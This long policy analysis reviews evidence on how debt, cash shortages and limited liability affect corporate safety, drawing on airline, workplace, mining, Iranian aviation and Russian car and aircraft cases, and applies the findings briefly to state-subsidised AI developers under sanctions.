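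In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave some parent companies stronger protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. The ruling changed the law only in some parts of the country, so Akey and Appel, in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, could compare affected subsidiaries with others. They found that stronger protection raised toxic emissions by 5 to 9 percent, and they traced the increase to lower investment in pollution control. Less solvent subsidiaries accounted for most of the increase, and production did not change.

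Dangerous assets can also end up with the owners least able to pay for them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue American oil and gas wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. After a transfer, wells produced about as much as comparable wells but were less likely to be plugged. The transfers may not have caused this difference, since buyers and sellers chose which wells to trade.

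### Gambling when failure is close

A judgment-proof firm skips precautions because it has little to lose, but a firm close to failure may go further and seek out risk. Suppose a company owes its lenders $50 million and will be worth $45 million if it tests its product properly before release. The lenders will take everything, leaving the owners with nothing. If the company skips the tests, it has a 30 percent chance of beating its rivals and being worth $100 million, and a 70 percent chance of being worth nothing. Its average value falls from $45 million to $30 million, but the owners' average return rises from nothing to $15 million. The lenders bear the loss, along with anyone the untested product injures. If the company had no debts, its owners would prefer to test.

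There is little direct evidence that firms gamble with safety in this way. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, Dionne and colleagues found in 1997 that debt affected the likelihood of airline accidents only among carriers whose debts exceeded their assets. That fits the theory, but such carriers also have the least cash for maintenance, so the result doesn't show whether they gambled with safety or couldn't afford to spend more on it.

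### Airline profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue), so that the cost of an accident could not lower the margin it was compared with. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

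This estimate falls slightly short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. But the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own long-run average, so it is unlikely to exist only because well-run airlines are both profitable and safe. The result supports a causal explanation but doesn't prove one, because something that changed within an airline, such as rapid growth, could still have affected both profits and accidents.

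The link was strongest among the smaller airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2 to 3 percent fewer accidents. Rose found no clear link among the largest. Accidents were too rare to establish that the groups really differed, so Rose also examined incidents, which are hazardous events short of an accident, at 26 airlines between 1981 and 1986. Each point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small airlines and 2 to 3 percent fewer at medium-sized ones. Large airlines had more reported incidents when profits were higher. Airlines have some discretion over what they report, but if struggling airlines hid incidents, the link at smaller airlines would look weaker than it was.

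Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator, may inspect them more strictly. If stricter inspection is the reason, a regulator can keep safety steady while a firm's profits fall. The data could not show which explanation was right, or whether poorer airlines cut maintenance, training or something else.

Evans studied 105 airlines from 1970 to 1987 and reached nearly the same estimate as Rose, though their data covered many of the same years. But according to BYU, a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline missed or beat its profitability goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent. Airlines may economize most when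 a small saving could bring them up to their target, and become more careful when the target is out of reach. Madsen's finding is also a correlation, but it resembles the result in race models that a competitor may be most tempted to cut corners when it is only slightly behind.

### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Workplace injuries are common enough to allow more precise tests. Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury records from 2002 to 2009 to the accounts of 2,251 American firms. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, a typical amount of variation in the sample, its injury rate was higher the following year by 5.6 percent of the average rate. For injuries that kept people off work, the increase was 6.5 percent. Debt in later years did not predict injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. Cohn and Wardlaw still did not regard this as strong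 evidence that debt caused injuries, because a third factor could have changed both.

They therefore looked for events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. Injuries fell at firms with such profits, compared with similar firms without them.
- In 2008, firms with large debts falling due could not easily borrow again. Their injuries rose compared with those of firms with less debt falling due.
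- When oil prices rose between 2002 and 2009, injuries fell at workplaces that produced no oil but belonged to oil companies.

These results imply that a firm's injuries would fall by 8.4 to 11.9 percent if its annual cash flow rose by 14.6 percent of its assets. The tax change is the most convincing of the three events, because injuries had followed almost the same trend in both groups beforehand. But when Cohn and Wardlaw compared firms only within the same industry, one version of the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The two groups in the 2008 comparison had been on different trends, and only 19 firms in the oil comparison owned oil businesses. Still, the three events affected different firms at different times, so it is unlikely that something other than money produced the same pattern in all of them.

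Other studies of debt mostly agree. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsened after firms broke the terms of their loans and creditors pressed them to cut costs. Nie and Zhao found more deaths in Chinese coal mines whose owners had more debt. But Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at American firms with more debt. Their sample was small, and Cohn and Wardlaw point out that a firm can make work more dangerous without breaking a rule.

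Private-equity buyouts are a more serious challenge, because the buyer usually loads the company with debt. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) matched injury records to 244 publicly traded American companies bought by private-equity firms between 1997 and 2007. Compared with similar workplaces elsewhere, injuries per employee fell by 11.1 to 15.0 percent between the four years before and the four years after the buyout. Inspectors also cited fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just reporting fewer injuries.

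Executives attributed the fall in injuries after buyouts to closer monitoring and a return to the company's main business. Injuries fell less where the buyout left more debt, which suggests that debt did some harm but better management outweighed it. However, buyers may have picked companies that were about to improve anyway.

### When production is worth more than safety

Money has a different effect when it comes from higher prices for a firm's own product. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied American metal mines over three decades, using world prices that no single mine could much influence. When the price of a mine's own metal rose by 1 percent, its injury rate rose by 0.15 percent and inspectors found 0.13 percent more violations. The mine had more money for safety, but the production it lost during each hour of training or repairs was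 now worth more.

Charles and colleagues then isolated the effect of cash by looking at mines whose parent company also mined another metal. When the price of the other metal rose, the parent had more money, but the first mine's output was no more valuable. A 1 percent rise in that price lowered the first mine's injury rate by 0.021 percent. This is among the best evidence that money itself improves safety, because world prices change for reasons that have little to do with any one mine. The effect may look small partly because the parent passes on only some of the extra cash.

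A developer in an AI race can be under pressure both from a shortage of cash and from the extremely high value of an early release. A subsidy that covers its extra costs would relieve only the shortage of cash.

### What changes when the state pays

Few AI developers under sanctions depend only on their own profits. If a state covers the extra cost of domestic chips, it can remove much of the budget pressure that made airlines and factories less safe. The subsidy also makes bankruptcy less likely, but a laboratory can still lose its funding to a rival. A director who fears this may gamble much as the owners of a failing company would, leaving the state and the public to bear the loss.

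The argument about liability applies less well to AI developers. If the law never makes a developer pay for the harm its models do, the developer is in the same position as Shavell's firm with no assets, however rich it is. Liability gives it no incentive to take care, so a higher price for chips cannot weaken that incentive. If the developer is liable but the state promises to pay, the promise works like free insurance. Shavell noted that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently from fear that it would make people careless. With such a promise in place, the developer's care depends on how well officials can check its precautions. Officials can easily confirm that a laboratory ran a required test, but they would find it much harder to tell whether its staff looked seriously for dangers the test did not cover.

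Officials may also hesitate to act on what they find. Regulators have declined to enforce clean-up laws against some American coal and gas companies, apparently because bankruptcy would leave taxpayers with the bill, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Too Liable To Regulate* (2026). A ministry that depends on one national AI laboratory could be just as reluctant to stop the laboratory's work, but for fear of losing it. The remedy that worked in Texas, where the worst drillers closed and safer ones took over their production, would not be available without another laboratory.

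The firms in these studies also paid for many of their own accidents. Airlines can lose customers after an accident, and Cohn and Wardlaw estimated that each workplace injury cost a firm about $99,000. An AI developer would bear little of the harm from a misused model, so it has less reason than an airline to protect its safety budget when money is short.

Even if a state pays all of a laboratory's bills, it can still deter managers who have no assets at stake by threatening to dismiss or imprison those responsible for an accident. Shavell considered criminal punishment a possible but costly remedy for judgment-proof firms. The threat of punishment would make managers more careful only if they expected the state to punish them more severely for an accident than for falling behind.

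## Iran's airlines under sanctions

Iran's airlines have often been short of money, but unlike the American carriers that Rose studied, they have also lost the legal right to buy many of the things that keep aircraft safe. The United States first imposed sanctions after the 1979 revolution, when Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. Presidential orders in 1995 and 1997 extended them to almost all trade, according to *The Impact of Sanctions upon Civil Aviation Safety* (Jalali, 2011), a McGill University law thesis. The rules also stopped foreign companies from selling Iran technology if American parts made up more than 10 percent of its value, which largely prevented Iran from buying new Airbus jets too.

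The most detailed list of what Iran lost comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards. It sent independent experts to Iran in April 2005. The Islamic Republic of Iran's *Continuity of the United States Trade Embargo* (2006), a paper for an ICAO conference, quotes their findings:

- Washington refused Boeing a licence to modify the struts, which hold the engines, on five 747 cargo aircraft belonging to Saha Airlines.
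- The American-made approach radars at Tehran and Shiraz had only one of two channels working, and Iran could not get parts to repair them.
- Some American manufacturers did not supply modification kits or service bulletins, which tell operators about faults and how to fix them.
- An American company with simulators abroad could not admit Iranian pilots, so training and proficiency checks for the Falcon 20 jet stopped.

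### How the airlines kept flying

Airlines turned to middlemen, older aircraft and their own workshops. Jalali describes airlines buying parts on black and counterfeit markets and switching to Russian-made aircraft such as Tupolevs, which had no American components. The switch added risk because Iran's technicians had trained on American aircraft and Eastern-bloc airliners had a worse safety record. Aviation professionals quoted in a 2009 Los Angeles Times article, *Iran's regulators seen as factor in crashes*, said Russian aircraft also came with weaker training, support and parts.

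Smugglers bring in spare parts and even whole aircraft, according to INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute. A December 2025 report summarized by Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, estimated that about 60 percent of the country's passenger aircraft could not fly and that the fleet's average age was about 28 years. Airlines strip the idle aircraft for parts and do repairs that a foreign workshop might otherwise have done. In September 2026, Iran Air returned an Airbus A319 to service after repairing an engine in-house, according to Press TV, part of Iran's state broadcaster (*Iran Air Airbus A319 returns to service after in-house engine repair*, 2026).

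The financial cost is harder to establish because smugglers' accounts are not public. Iran could still get aircraft if it paid enough. In Tasnim's *Iran among Top 10 Countries in Observing Flight Safety Standards*, the head of the aviation regulator said private airlines had bought 38 planes in 18 months despite tight sanctions.

### The accident record

Bourse & Bazaar's 2018 analysis *For Iranian Passengers, Old Planes and Few Parts* counted 41 accidents to Iranian commercial aircraft inside Iran in 20 years. These made up 6 percent of the world's accidents, while Iran had 0.6 percent of the world's passenger journeys, so its accident rate was 10 times the world average. Because both percentages are rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 8.5 to 12. Chance adds more uncertainty, since a count of 41 is compatible with a long-run average of roughly 29 to 56 accidents per 20 years.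 That would put the ratio between 7 and 14, which is still too high for luck to explain the gap.

Iran had 1.89 deaths per million journeys and other countries had 0.34, a ratio of 5.6. This gap is smaller than the gap in accidents because the average Iranian accident killed only about half as many people as the average accident elsewhere. But the death rate is much less reliable than the accident count, because people died in only nine of the 20 years. A Caspian Airlines crash in July 2009 killed 168 people, and one more or one fewer crash that size would noticeably change the result.

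Using passenger journeys as the denominator can also distort the ratio. Most of the danger in flying comes at take-off and landing, so accidents depend more on the number of flights than on the number of passengers. If Iran's planes were smaller or emptier than average, it might have had 1 percent of the world's flights, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 6. However, the analysis left out accidents abroad while including international journeys in the passenger totals, which understates the ratio.

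The accident total also depends on what counts as an accident. Jalali counted 18 accidents to Iranian commercial airlines between 1991 and 2011, less than half of Bourse & Bazaar's total for a period of similar length. Ten of the 18 involved Eastern-bloc aircraft, but that would show those aircraft were more dangerous only if they made fewer than 10 of every 18 flights.

The *National Aviation Safety Plan* (2024) from Iran's Civil Aviation Authority has newer figures, covering 2016 to 2023. One table lists 10 commercial accidents in Iran, another lists 16, and a third lists 14 for commercial aircraft registered there. The plan also records about 2.3 million aircraft movements. If two movements make one flight, Iran had between 9 and 14 accidents per million flights, compared with 3.4 at the average American airline in the early 1980s. This comparison is rough, because the movements may include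 foreign and private aircraft and the definitions of an accident may differ.

The 242 deaths in the first of those tables match the combined toll of two disasters. An Aseman Airlines plane hit a mountain in February 2018, killing 66 people, and Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176. Most of the deaths in the table therefore had nothing to do with maintenance.

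The plan's figures end in 2023, and later evidence mostly concerns the state of the fleet. On September 8, 2026, the United States imposed sanctions on all of Iran's remaining active airlines, Raufoglu reported in *US Sanctions All Remaining Iranian Airlines In Sweeping Aviation Crackdown*. The sanctions covered 27 more airlines and, for the first time, foreign suppliers and intermediaries, according to Mina's *Irans Flottenkrise* (2026). They stopped some flights at short notice, according to Al-Monitor's *Iranians face arduous journeys as US sanctions ground planes* (2026). In October, Iran withdrew 41 McDonnell Douglas jets from service over possible engine defects, the German news agency dpa reported in *Iran zieht 41 Flugzeuge aus dem Verkehr* (2026).

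### Blaming the sanctions

The experts ICAO sent in 2005 concluded that the embargo had made flying in Iran less safe. In the month they were sent, the landing gear of a Saha Boeing 707 broke on landing and a child died. The experts expected the restrictions on maintenance to cause similar accidents, and argued that any sanctions should protect a minimum level of safety. Bourse & Bazaar also quotes a 2010 ICAO audit, which found that Iranian carriers could not meet most of the agency's safety and maintenance standards because they lacked access to newer aircraft, parts and after-sales service.

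Jalali argues that withholding parts violates passengers' right to life and compares its effects to those of hijacking. This legal argument doesn't establish how many accidents the embargo caused. One of the thesis's examples is a plane that crashed into a Tehran apartment block in December 2005, but it belonged to the air force. The 2005 findings are better evidence because they identify particular parts and the licence that Washington refused. However, Iran chose which passages to quote and had an obvious interest in the choice.

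### Blaming Iran's own authorities

The Washington Institute's *Iran's Aviation Accidents Aren't Caused by U.S. Sanctions*, written in response to the helicopter crash that killed President Ebrahim Raisi in May 2024, argues that Iran passed up safer options. American rules allow case-by-case licences for goods that make civil aviation safer, but Iran repeatedly hesitated to apply, partly out of hostility to the United States. Officials and their relatives preferred to buy secondhand aircraft and parts through front companies because those deals earned them larger commissions. Raisi's helicopter apparently had no working emergency locator, although suppliers in many countries besides the United States sell them, and it took off despite a forecast of bad weather.

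An Iranian airline official made similar accusations to the Los Angeles Times in 2009. Regulators had closed Aria Air because its fleet was outdated, then let it restart under a slightly different name. In March 2009 they allowed it to lease aging Russian-made planes. One caught fire on a runway that July, killing 16 people, including the airline's managing director. The official said the director had always known someone powerful enough to keep the airline open. Regulators also kept investigations secret and declined to blacklist incompetent pilots. The official still accepted that sanctions caused many of the industry's safety problems.

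The government also held down fares and, to please members of parliament, pressed airlines to fly loss-making routes. Airlines that paid more for parts could not recover the money from passengers, so the fare controls made the embargo more harmful.

Oversight remained weak. According to the Civil Aviation Authority of Islamic Republic of Iran, a 2022 ICAO audit found shortages of qualified staff and problems with licensing, inspection and the correction of known faults. Iran had also struggled to set up an independent accident investigator. The official quoted by Tasnim said an earlier ICAO inspection had rated Iran above the world average on seven of eight measures. But ICAO's audits grade a government's oversight, so even a good score would not show that the airlines' aircraft were sound.

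The two explanations overlap more than their supporters admit. Jalali argues that embargoes create black markets that enrich a regime's insiders, and the Washington Institute describes insiders who profit from such a market, so the sanctions may have caused part of the corruption. Military influence is harder to attribute. The report summarized by Iran International calls Mahan Air and Qeshm Fars Air logistical arms of the Revolutionary Guards, and smuggling presumably favours airlines with such connections. But the United States imposed the sanctions partly because the Guards were using civilian planes to carry weapons.

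The sides also disagree about the licences. Iran complained in 2006 that the United States had not honoured the safety exception. A count of applications and refusals would settle much of this, but neither the Iranian paper nor the Washington Institute gives one. Part of the disagreement may come from the wording of the exception, which covered American-made passenger aircraft, while the Saha jets that Boeing could not modify carried cargo.

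### What comparisons can settle

The nuclear agreement that took effect in January 2016 let Iran buy finished commercial aircraft and removed Iran Air from the American sanctions list (Ölçen, 2024, *The Lessons from Sanctions on Iran*). Iran could then have bought hundreds of new jets, but very few deals went through, partly because banks still considered the country too risky. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, its Treasury announced that it would cancel the manufacturers' export licences (ch-aviation, *Washington orders suppliers to axe Iran aircraft contracts*). The period is therefore not a clean test of lifting sanctions, because Iran's fleet changed much less than the rules on what it could order.

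The sanctions relief was also too short for any effect on safety to show up in the accident record. At two accidents a year, Iran would have had four or five in those 28 months on average, or two or three if the relief had halved the danger. But even with no improvement, there was about a one-in-six chance of two or fewer. The orders for new jets are evidence against the Washington Institute's claim that Tehran never felt a need to return to legitimate purchases, although airlines want new jets for reasons other than safety.

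Comparing Iran's airlines with similar ones elsewhere would be more useful than comparing them with the world average, because most of the world's passengers fly with richer carriers. If airlines with similar incomes and equally old jets had three times the world's accident rate, Iran's rate, at 10 times the world average, would be about three times theirs. Some of the excess would probably remain without sanctions, because weak laws, powerless regulators, scarce expertise and small budgets also make flying dangerous in poor countries that can buy parts freely.

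Comparing Iran's airlines with others whose fleets are equally old would isolate the effect of losing parts and advice, but it would miss part of the harm, because the sanctions are one reason Iran's aircraft are old. Comparing them with airlines in countries with similar incomes, regardless of fleet age, would include the effect of flying older planes, but sanctions have also reduced Iran's income. Russia's airlines, which lost Western support in 2022, are another possible comparison. All Iranian airlines faced the embargo in 2009, but Aria had a reputation for ignoring safety standards, so management evidently made a difference even under the same restrictions.

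The little public evidence suggests that missing parts were not the main cause of Iran's accidents. If they were, technical failures should account for an unusually large share of the accidents. The airline official blamed mostly pilots, and the regulator's table lists two fatal accidents, which killed 242 people, as a collision with terrain and a security event. Ölçen attributes the great majority of aviation accidents in general to maintenance, but neither of these two fits that pattern.

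But the cause recorded for an accident doesn't show whether sanctions contributed to it. A pilot may make a mistake because they had too little simulator time, and a part may fail because the airline neglected it. The regulator lists warning equipment, flight planning and weak oversight among the factors behind terrain collisions.

### Unwilling or unable

An airline is unable to buy a safety part or service if nobody will sell it at a price the airline can pay. It is unwilling if it could buy the item but chooses to spend the money on something else. The strut modification is a case of inability, because Boeing could not do the work without a licence. The missing emergency locator, Aria's second licence and the secrecy about accidents look like unwillingness. The last two do because closing a bad airline or publishing a report requires nothing from abroad.

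Many parts fall between these cases because smugglers can supply them at a high price, which a strong airline may be able to pay when a weak one can't. An airline can also pay for safety and not get it, because the part may be counterfeit.

An airline that cannot get a part can still ground the aircraft. The 2005 experts wrote that Saha would "have to put them back into operation" without the strut modification, but the airline and its regulator could have kept them grounded. The embargo prevented Saha only from flying those jets safely. An AI developer that lacks the compute to test a model can likewise hold the model back. Iran's many idle aircraft suggest that its airlines often accept the loss of capacity, though some of those planes may be missing too many parts to fly.

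The McDonnell Douglas jets involved both problems. *Details of the Halt to MD Aircraft Operations* (Asgari, 2026), a Persian-language news report, says that on October 5, 2026, the head of the regulator announced that the jets could fly only if airlines had fully carried out every airworthiness directive, a mandatory safety instruction. The regulator had already kept the jets under special rules for three and a half years. *Iran zieht 41 Flugzeuge aus dem Verkehr* reports that Sara Fallah, a member of parliament, then accused airlines of using the high price of parts as a pretext. If the parts were for sale, it was possible to comply, although some airlines may not have been able to afford them. Grounding the jets required no foreign parts, and the regulator could have done it at any time in those three and a half years.

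## Russian cars and airliners after 2022

Russia's carmakers and airlines relied heavily on Western suppliers until Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, then lost most of them within weeks. Their situation since then can be compared with recent normal years, which Iran's airlines lack because they have been under sanctions for so long.

### New cars without airbags

Western countries banned sales of car parts to Russia, and BMW, Ford, Volkswagen and other companies stopped production there, Malay Mail reported. On May 12, 2022, the Russian government approved a decree that allowed new cars without airbags, anti-lock brakes (ABS) or electronic stability control (ESC), which helps drivers avoid skids. The exemption was to last until February 1, 2023, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Scraps Several Key Car Safety Standards As Western Producers Exit Market*.

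According to *Explanations Regarding Government Resolution No. 1269 of 15 July 2022*, a Russian-language legal guide, the decree also dropped the oblique frontal and side crash tests, which a car without airbags might have failed. It applied mainly to the largest manufacturers, and it made a state institute called NAMI, rather than accredited laboratories, responsible for approving their cars. Four days after the decree, RFE/RL reports, Renault announced that it would sell its 67.69 percent stake in AvtoVAZ, the maker of Lada cars, to NAMI. The institute would then have a financial reason to approve AvtoVAZ's cars.

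AvtoVAZ resumed production on June 8 with a simplified version of its Granta. AvtoVAZ (2022) said it had designed the car to avoid shortages of imported parts. According to Motor1's *It's 2022 But The Lada Granta Classic Is Built Without Airbags* (2022), the car had no airbags, ABS, ESC or seat-belt pretensioners, which tighten the belts in a crash. It did have heated mirrors and painted door mouldings, which AvtoVAZ had previously kept for more expensive versions.

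### When the equipment came back

Safety equipment returned to different models at different times, and airbags disappeared a second time:

- On August 1, 2022, the emergency-call system returned to the Granta and the Niva Legend, according to LADA. Someone in the car had to press a button, because the system no longer called for help automatically after a crash.
- On August 23, 2022, AvtoVAZ (2022) put a driver's airbag back in every Granta. Buyers of more expensive versions could add a passenger airbag and pretensioners, according to NAPI (2022), a Russian industrial news agency.
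- In late 2023 and early 2024, AvtoVAZ again made some Grantas and Vestas without airbags.
- On February 7, 2024, both front airbags returned to all new Vestas. By mid-March they were available on the Granta too, according to NAPI's *Production of Lada Granta with airbags has been re-launched at AvtoVAZ* (2024).
- For the 2024 model year, the Niva Legend regained ABS, which it had lacked since mid-2022, Carscoops reported.
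- In August 2024, AvtoVAZ was ready to restore ESC, which includes ABS, to the Vesta, according to NAPI's *Serial production of LADA Vesta with ESC will start* (2024).
- In November 2024, the Niva Travel regained airbags and ABS, but only in its most expensive version, according to www1.ru's *Back to Full Equipment* (2024).

The second loss of airbags is good evidence that the shortage caused the drop in safety, because little else about the company changed at the time. According to AvtoVAZ (2024), a foreign supplier stopped shipping airbags in autumn 2023 because of sanctions on AvtoVAZ itself. The company used up its stock around the end of the year, then made cars without airbags until a new supplier's airbags had passed their tests. It said the changeover took three months, including crash tests, compared with the usual year or more.

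But AvtoVAZ could have stopped the line or stored the cars until airbags arrived, so the shortage did not force it to sell unsafe cars. It said it continued so that its staff would stay employed and its suppliers busy. In June 2024, three months after airbags became available again, buyers could still get a Granta without them for 699,900 roubles, according to NAPI's *AvtoVAZ plans to return climate control to the updated LADA Granta* (2024). By then, cars without airbags were probably still on sale because of price or unsold stock.

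The government took longer than AvtoVAZ to restore the old standard. Its exemption was meant to last less than nine months but remained in some form for more than two years. The company said that its cars without airbags met the rules in force in early 2024, a year after the decree was due to expire. In October 2024, the industry ministry was still planning to end the simplified rules from 2025, with exceptions for pedestrian protection and emergency-call devices until that June, according to www1.ru's *Ministry of Industry and Trade to abolish simplified technical regulations* (2024).

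Chinese parts made much of the recovery possible. *Russia is grappling with an influx of Chinese-made cars* (Wiśniewska, 2025) credits them, including ABS and electronics, with reviving an industry that had collapsed in 2022. It is less clear whether Lada's airbags use Chinese parts, because AvtoVAZ didn't name its new supplier or say which country it is in. NAPI describes the Vesta's ESC as Russian-developed, but it could still contain Chinese components. Buying Chinese parts spared Russia much of the cost of making everything itself, but it also made the industry dependent on China.

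In July 2025, Russia's standards agency banned sales of certain trucks from four Chinese brands, citing poor brakes and excessive noise. Wiśniewska regards the ban as a way to protect Russian carmakers from Chinese competition. The government had earlier allowed Russian manufacturers to leave out anti-lock brakes.

### Keeping Western jets flying

Airlines could not redesign their aircraft to do without foreign parts. Russia had 1,287 passenger planes in April 2022, and the 817 foreign-made ones carried 95 percent of its air traffic, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Flying blind* (2023). Foreign companies owned 700 of them. Bermuda and Ireland, where many were registered, moved in March 2022 to suspend the planes' airworthiness certificates. Russia responded with a law that let airlines register the planes in Russia, and it began issuing its own certificates, Fortune (2022) reported.

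The change removed foreign oversight from the safest part of the fleet. Novaya Gazeta Europe calculated that between 2000 and February 2022, the chance of dying was 20 times higher in a plane that Russia registered and maintained than in a leased one. Oversight probably explains only part of that difference, because the Russian-registered planes included old Soviet models that served remote airfields.

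Russian airlines, like Iran's, strip idle aircraft for parts, a practice that Russia legalized in 2023. RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that Aeroflot, Russia's largest airline, would acquire cargo planes solely to dismantle them, in a deal worth about $130 million and funded by the state's National Wealth Fund. But an engineer quoted in The Insider's *We were flying with paper maps* said that stripping had spread less than people expected because airlines could buy parts unofficially.

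These purchases go through middlemen in countries such as Turkey and China. The engineer said that Aeroflot pays two to three times the normal price and cannot verify the quality of what it receives. According to customs data in the same article, Russia's imports of aircraft engines and components fell from $152 million in 2021 to $43 million in 2024. At two to three times the price, $43 million buys 9 to 14 percent of what $152 million bought before. The real fall may be smaller, since some parts could enter under false descriptions. Middlemen can also supply whole aircraft. The Insider traced an Airbus that flew from storage in Istanbul to Oman in April 2026 and reached Moscow with a Russian registration a month later.

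Russia also lost access to manufacturer-approved repair centres. It opened its own, and in late 2022 it allowed airlines to use parts that the aircraft's makers had not approved. According to Euromaidan Press, Ukrainian military intelligence alleges that some workshops make parts by hand from unsuitable materials, but the agency has an obvious interest in making Russian aviation look dangerous.

Russian aviation workers told The Insider about subtler changes. They said mechanics still carried out checks on schedule but could not replace everything that wore out. When Aeroflot ran short of brakes, it told pilots to use them sparingly and turn off at the far end of the runway, which increased the risk of overrunning it when it was slippery. An engineer also said that the airline had rewritten its list of faults a plane may fly with, so many defects that used to ground an aircraft no longer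 did. Passengers could not see this list, whereas car buyers could learn from a Granta's specifications that it had no airbags.

Airlines in Russia would have faced some new dangers even if sanctions had not cut off their suppliers. Wartime jamming and false satellite signals gave aircraft the wrong position, and pilots said this forced them to switch off collision warnings. A cyberattack in July 2025 erased many of Aeroflot's records of where its parts came from and how long they had been in use.

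### More faults without more crashes

Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian news outlet in exile, counted more than 800 malfunctions that led to cancelled flights or emergency landings between January and late November 2025, compared with just over 200 a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* (2025).

A change in counting probably explains much of that increase. The outlet had earlier reported 208 incidents by the end of November 2024. That total covered only aircraft that were officially ready to fly and had passengers on board, so it left out faults crews found while preparing for a flight, according to 112.ua's *The number of incidents involving Russian aircraft reached a record in 2024* (2024). The 2025 count included cancelled flights, and airlines often cancel flights because of faults found on the ground.

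The outlet also changed its sources. In 2023 it collected cases from news reports, an aviation website and the Interstate Aviation Committee, which tracks accidents in Russia and neighbouring countries. Its 2025 figures came from the monitoring channel Aviaincident. The comparison figure for 2024 is so close to 208 that the outlet seems to have compared a broad count for 2025 with a narrow one for 2024.

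*Is Flying in Russia as Deadly as it Seems?* (The Moscow Times, 2025) reports that JACDEC, a German firm that tracks airline safety, found a much smaller change. The number of aircraft destroyed each year stayed roughly level, and serious incidents rose only slightly. Minor and serious incidents together averaged 66 a year from 2022 and passed 60 by October 2025, which would mean roughly 70 to 80 for the full year. JACDEC's chief executive blamed part of the increase since 2022 on shortages of certified parts, but noted that public sources had become more complete. But a Russian flight safety executive suspected that airline workers were choosing not to report incidents.

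Some of the increase is probably real. Under its earlier method, Novaya Gazeta Europe found more than 120 incidents in the first eight months of 2023, compared with an average of 55 in the same months of 2018 to 2022, even though Russian airlines were flying less. Foreign-made planes accounted for about 60 percent of the 2023 incidents, a share that had never before exceeded 40 percent. On those figures, incidents involving foreign planes more than tripled, from at most 22 to about 72, while those involving domestic planes rose by no more than 45 percent, from at least 33 to about 48. Better reporting should have affected both groups, so the larger rise among foreign planes suggests that the loss of parts and maintenance caused some of the increase.

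More faults do not necessarily cause more crashes, because airliners have backups for most equipment and can land safely after losing an engine. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia had 10 aircraft engine failures in one week* (2025) describes pilots who shut down an engine after landing because its thrust reverser, which helps slow the plane, had malfunctioned. Turning a plane back or canceling a flight also prevents a fault from becoming more dangerous, but passengers lose time and the airline loses income.

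Fatal crashes are also too rare to reveal a moderate rise in danger. Suppose Russia normally had two a year, or six in three years. If the danger had doubled, the chance of six or fewer in three years would be about 5 percent. If it had risen by half, the chance would be about 21 percent. The steady record therefore makes a doubling unlikely but cannot rule out a smaller increase.

Russia's deadliest crash of 2025 shows how hard it is to attribute any one accident to sanctions. In July, an Antonov An-24 built in 1976 crashed near Tynda, in the Far East, killing all 48 people on board. Investigators considered crew error the most likely cause. Oleksandr Laneckij, an aviation consultant, argued that such an old plane would probably have left service without sanctions. But he also said that many remote airports could not handle newer or larger jets, which would be true even without sanctions.

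After the crash, the authorities grounded the airline and ordered inspections of 51 regional carriers, starting in December 2025. Steven Harris, a historian of Russian aviation, credited officials with trying to prevent further accidents, but suspected that the inspections could also help the state take over smaller airlines. Laneckij noted that Aeroflot had an interest in driving out weaker competitors.

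In 2026, Russian airlines appeared to be giving up capacity to keep the rest of their fleets flying. In June, 130 of the 673 aircraft at 11 airlines that carry more than 90 percent of Russia's passengers were not flying, according to a Kommersant report cited in HNonline.sk's *V Rusku je každé piate lietadlo uzemnené* (2026). Engine problems had grounded 32 of S7's 104 aircraft, all Airbus A320neos, according to Teraz.sk's *Médiá* (2026). A pilot told The Insider that the newest A320 engines were temperamental and very hard to maintain, so some might have needed long repairs even without sanctions. Industry insiders told Roslyakov (2026), in *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline*, that Russia had so far avoided a safety crisis but that its fleet would keep shrinking.

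### Building replacements

In 2022 Russia adopted a programme to replace its Western jets with domestic ones. The government promised more than a thousand new aircraft by 2030, but factories lacked skilled workers and equipment, as Russia.Post explains. One manufacturer was due to build 11 Tupolev Tu-214s by 2025 but had delivered only one by the end of that year, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine (2026).

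The more important aircraft are the SJ-100, a version of the Superjet regional airliner with Russian parts in place of foreign ones, and the larger MC-21, a rival to the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. Spending on the MC-21 had reportedly reached 100 billion roubles by its unveiling in 2016, according to bv.world's *Russia's Aviation Industry*. That was before Russia had to replace the aircraft's American engines, foreign wing materials and avionics, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of self-reliance.

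The loss of performance is easier to measure. RFE/RL reports that the redesigned MC-21 is about 6 tonnes heavier and that its range has fallen by a quarter, from 5,100 to 3,830 kilometres. In July 2026, managers told President Vladimir Putin that a shorter version would fly about 5,000 kilometres, and he insisted on a longer range.

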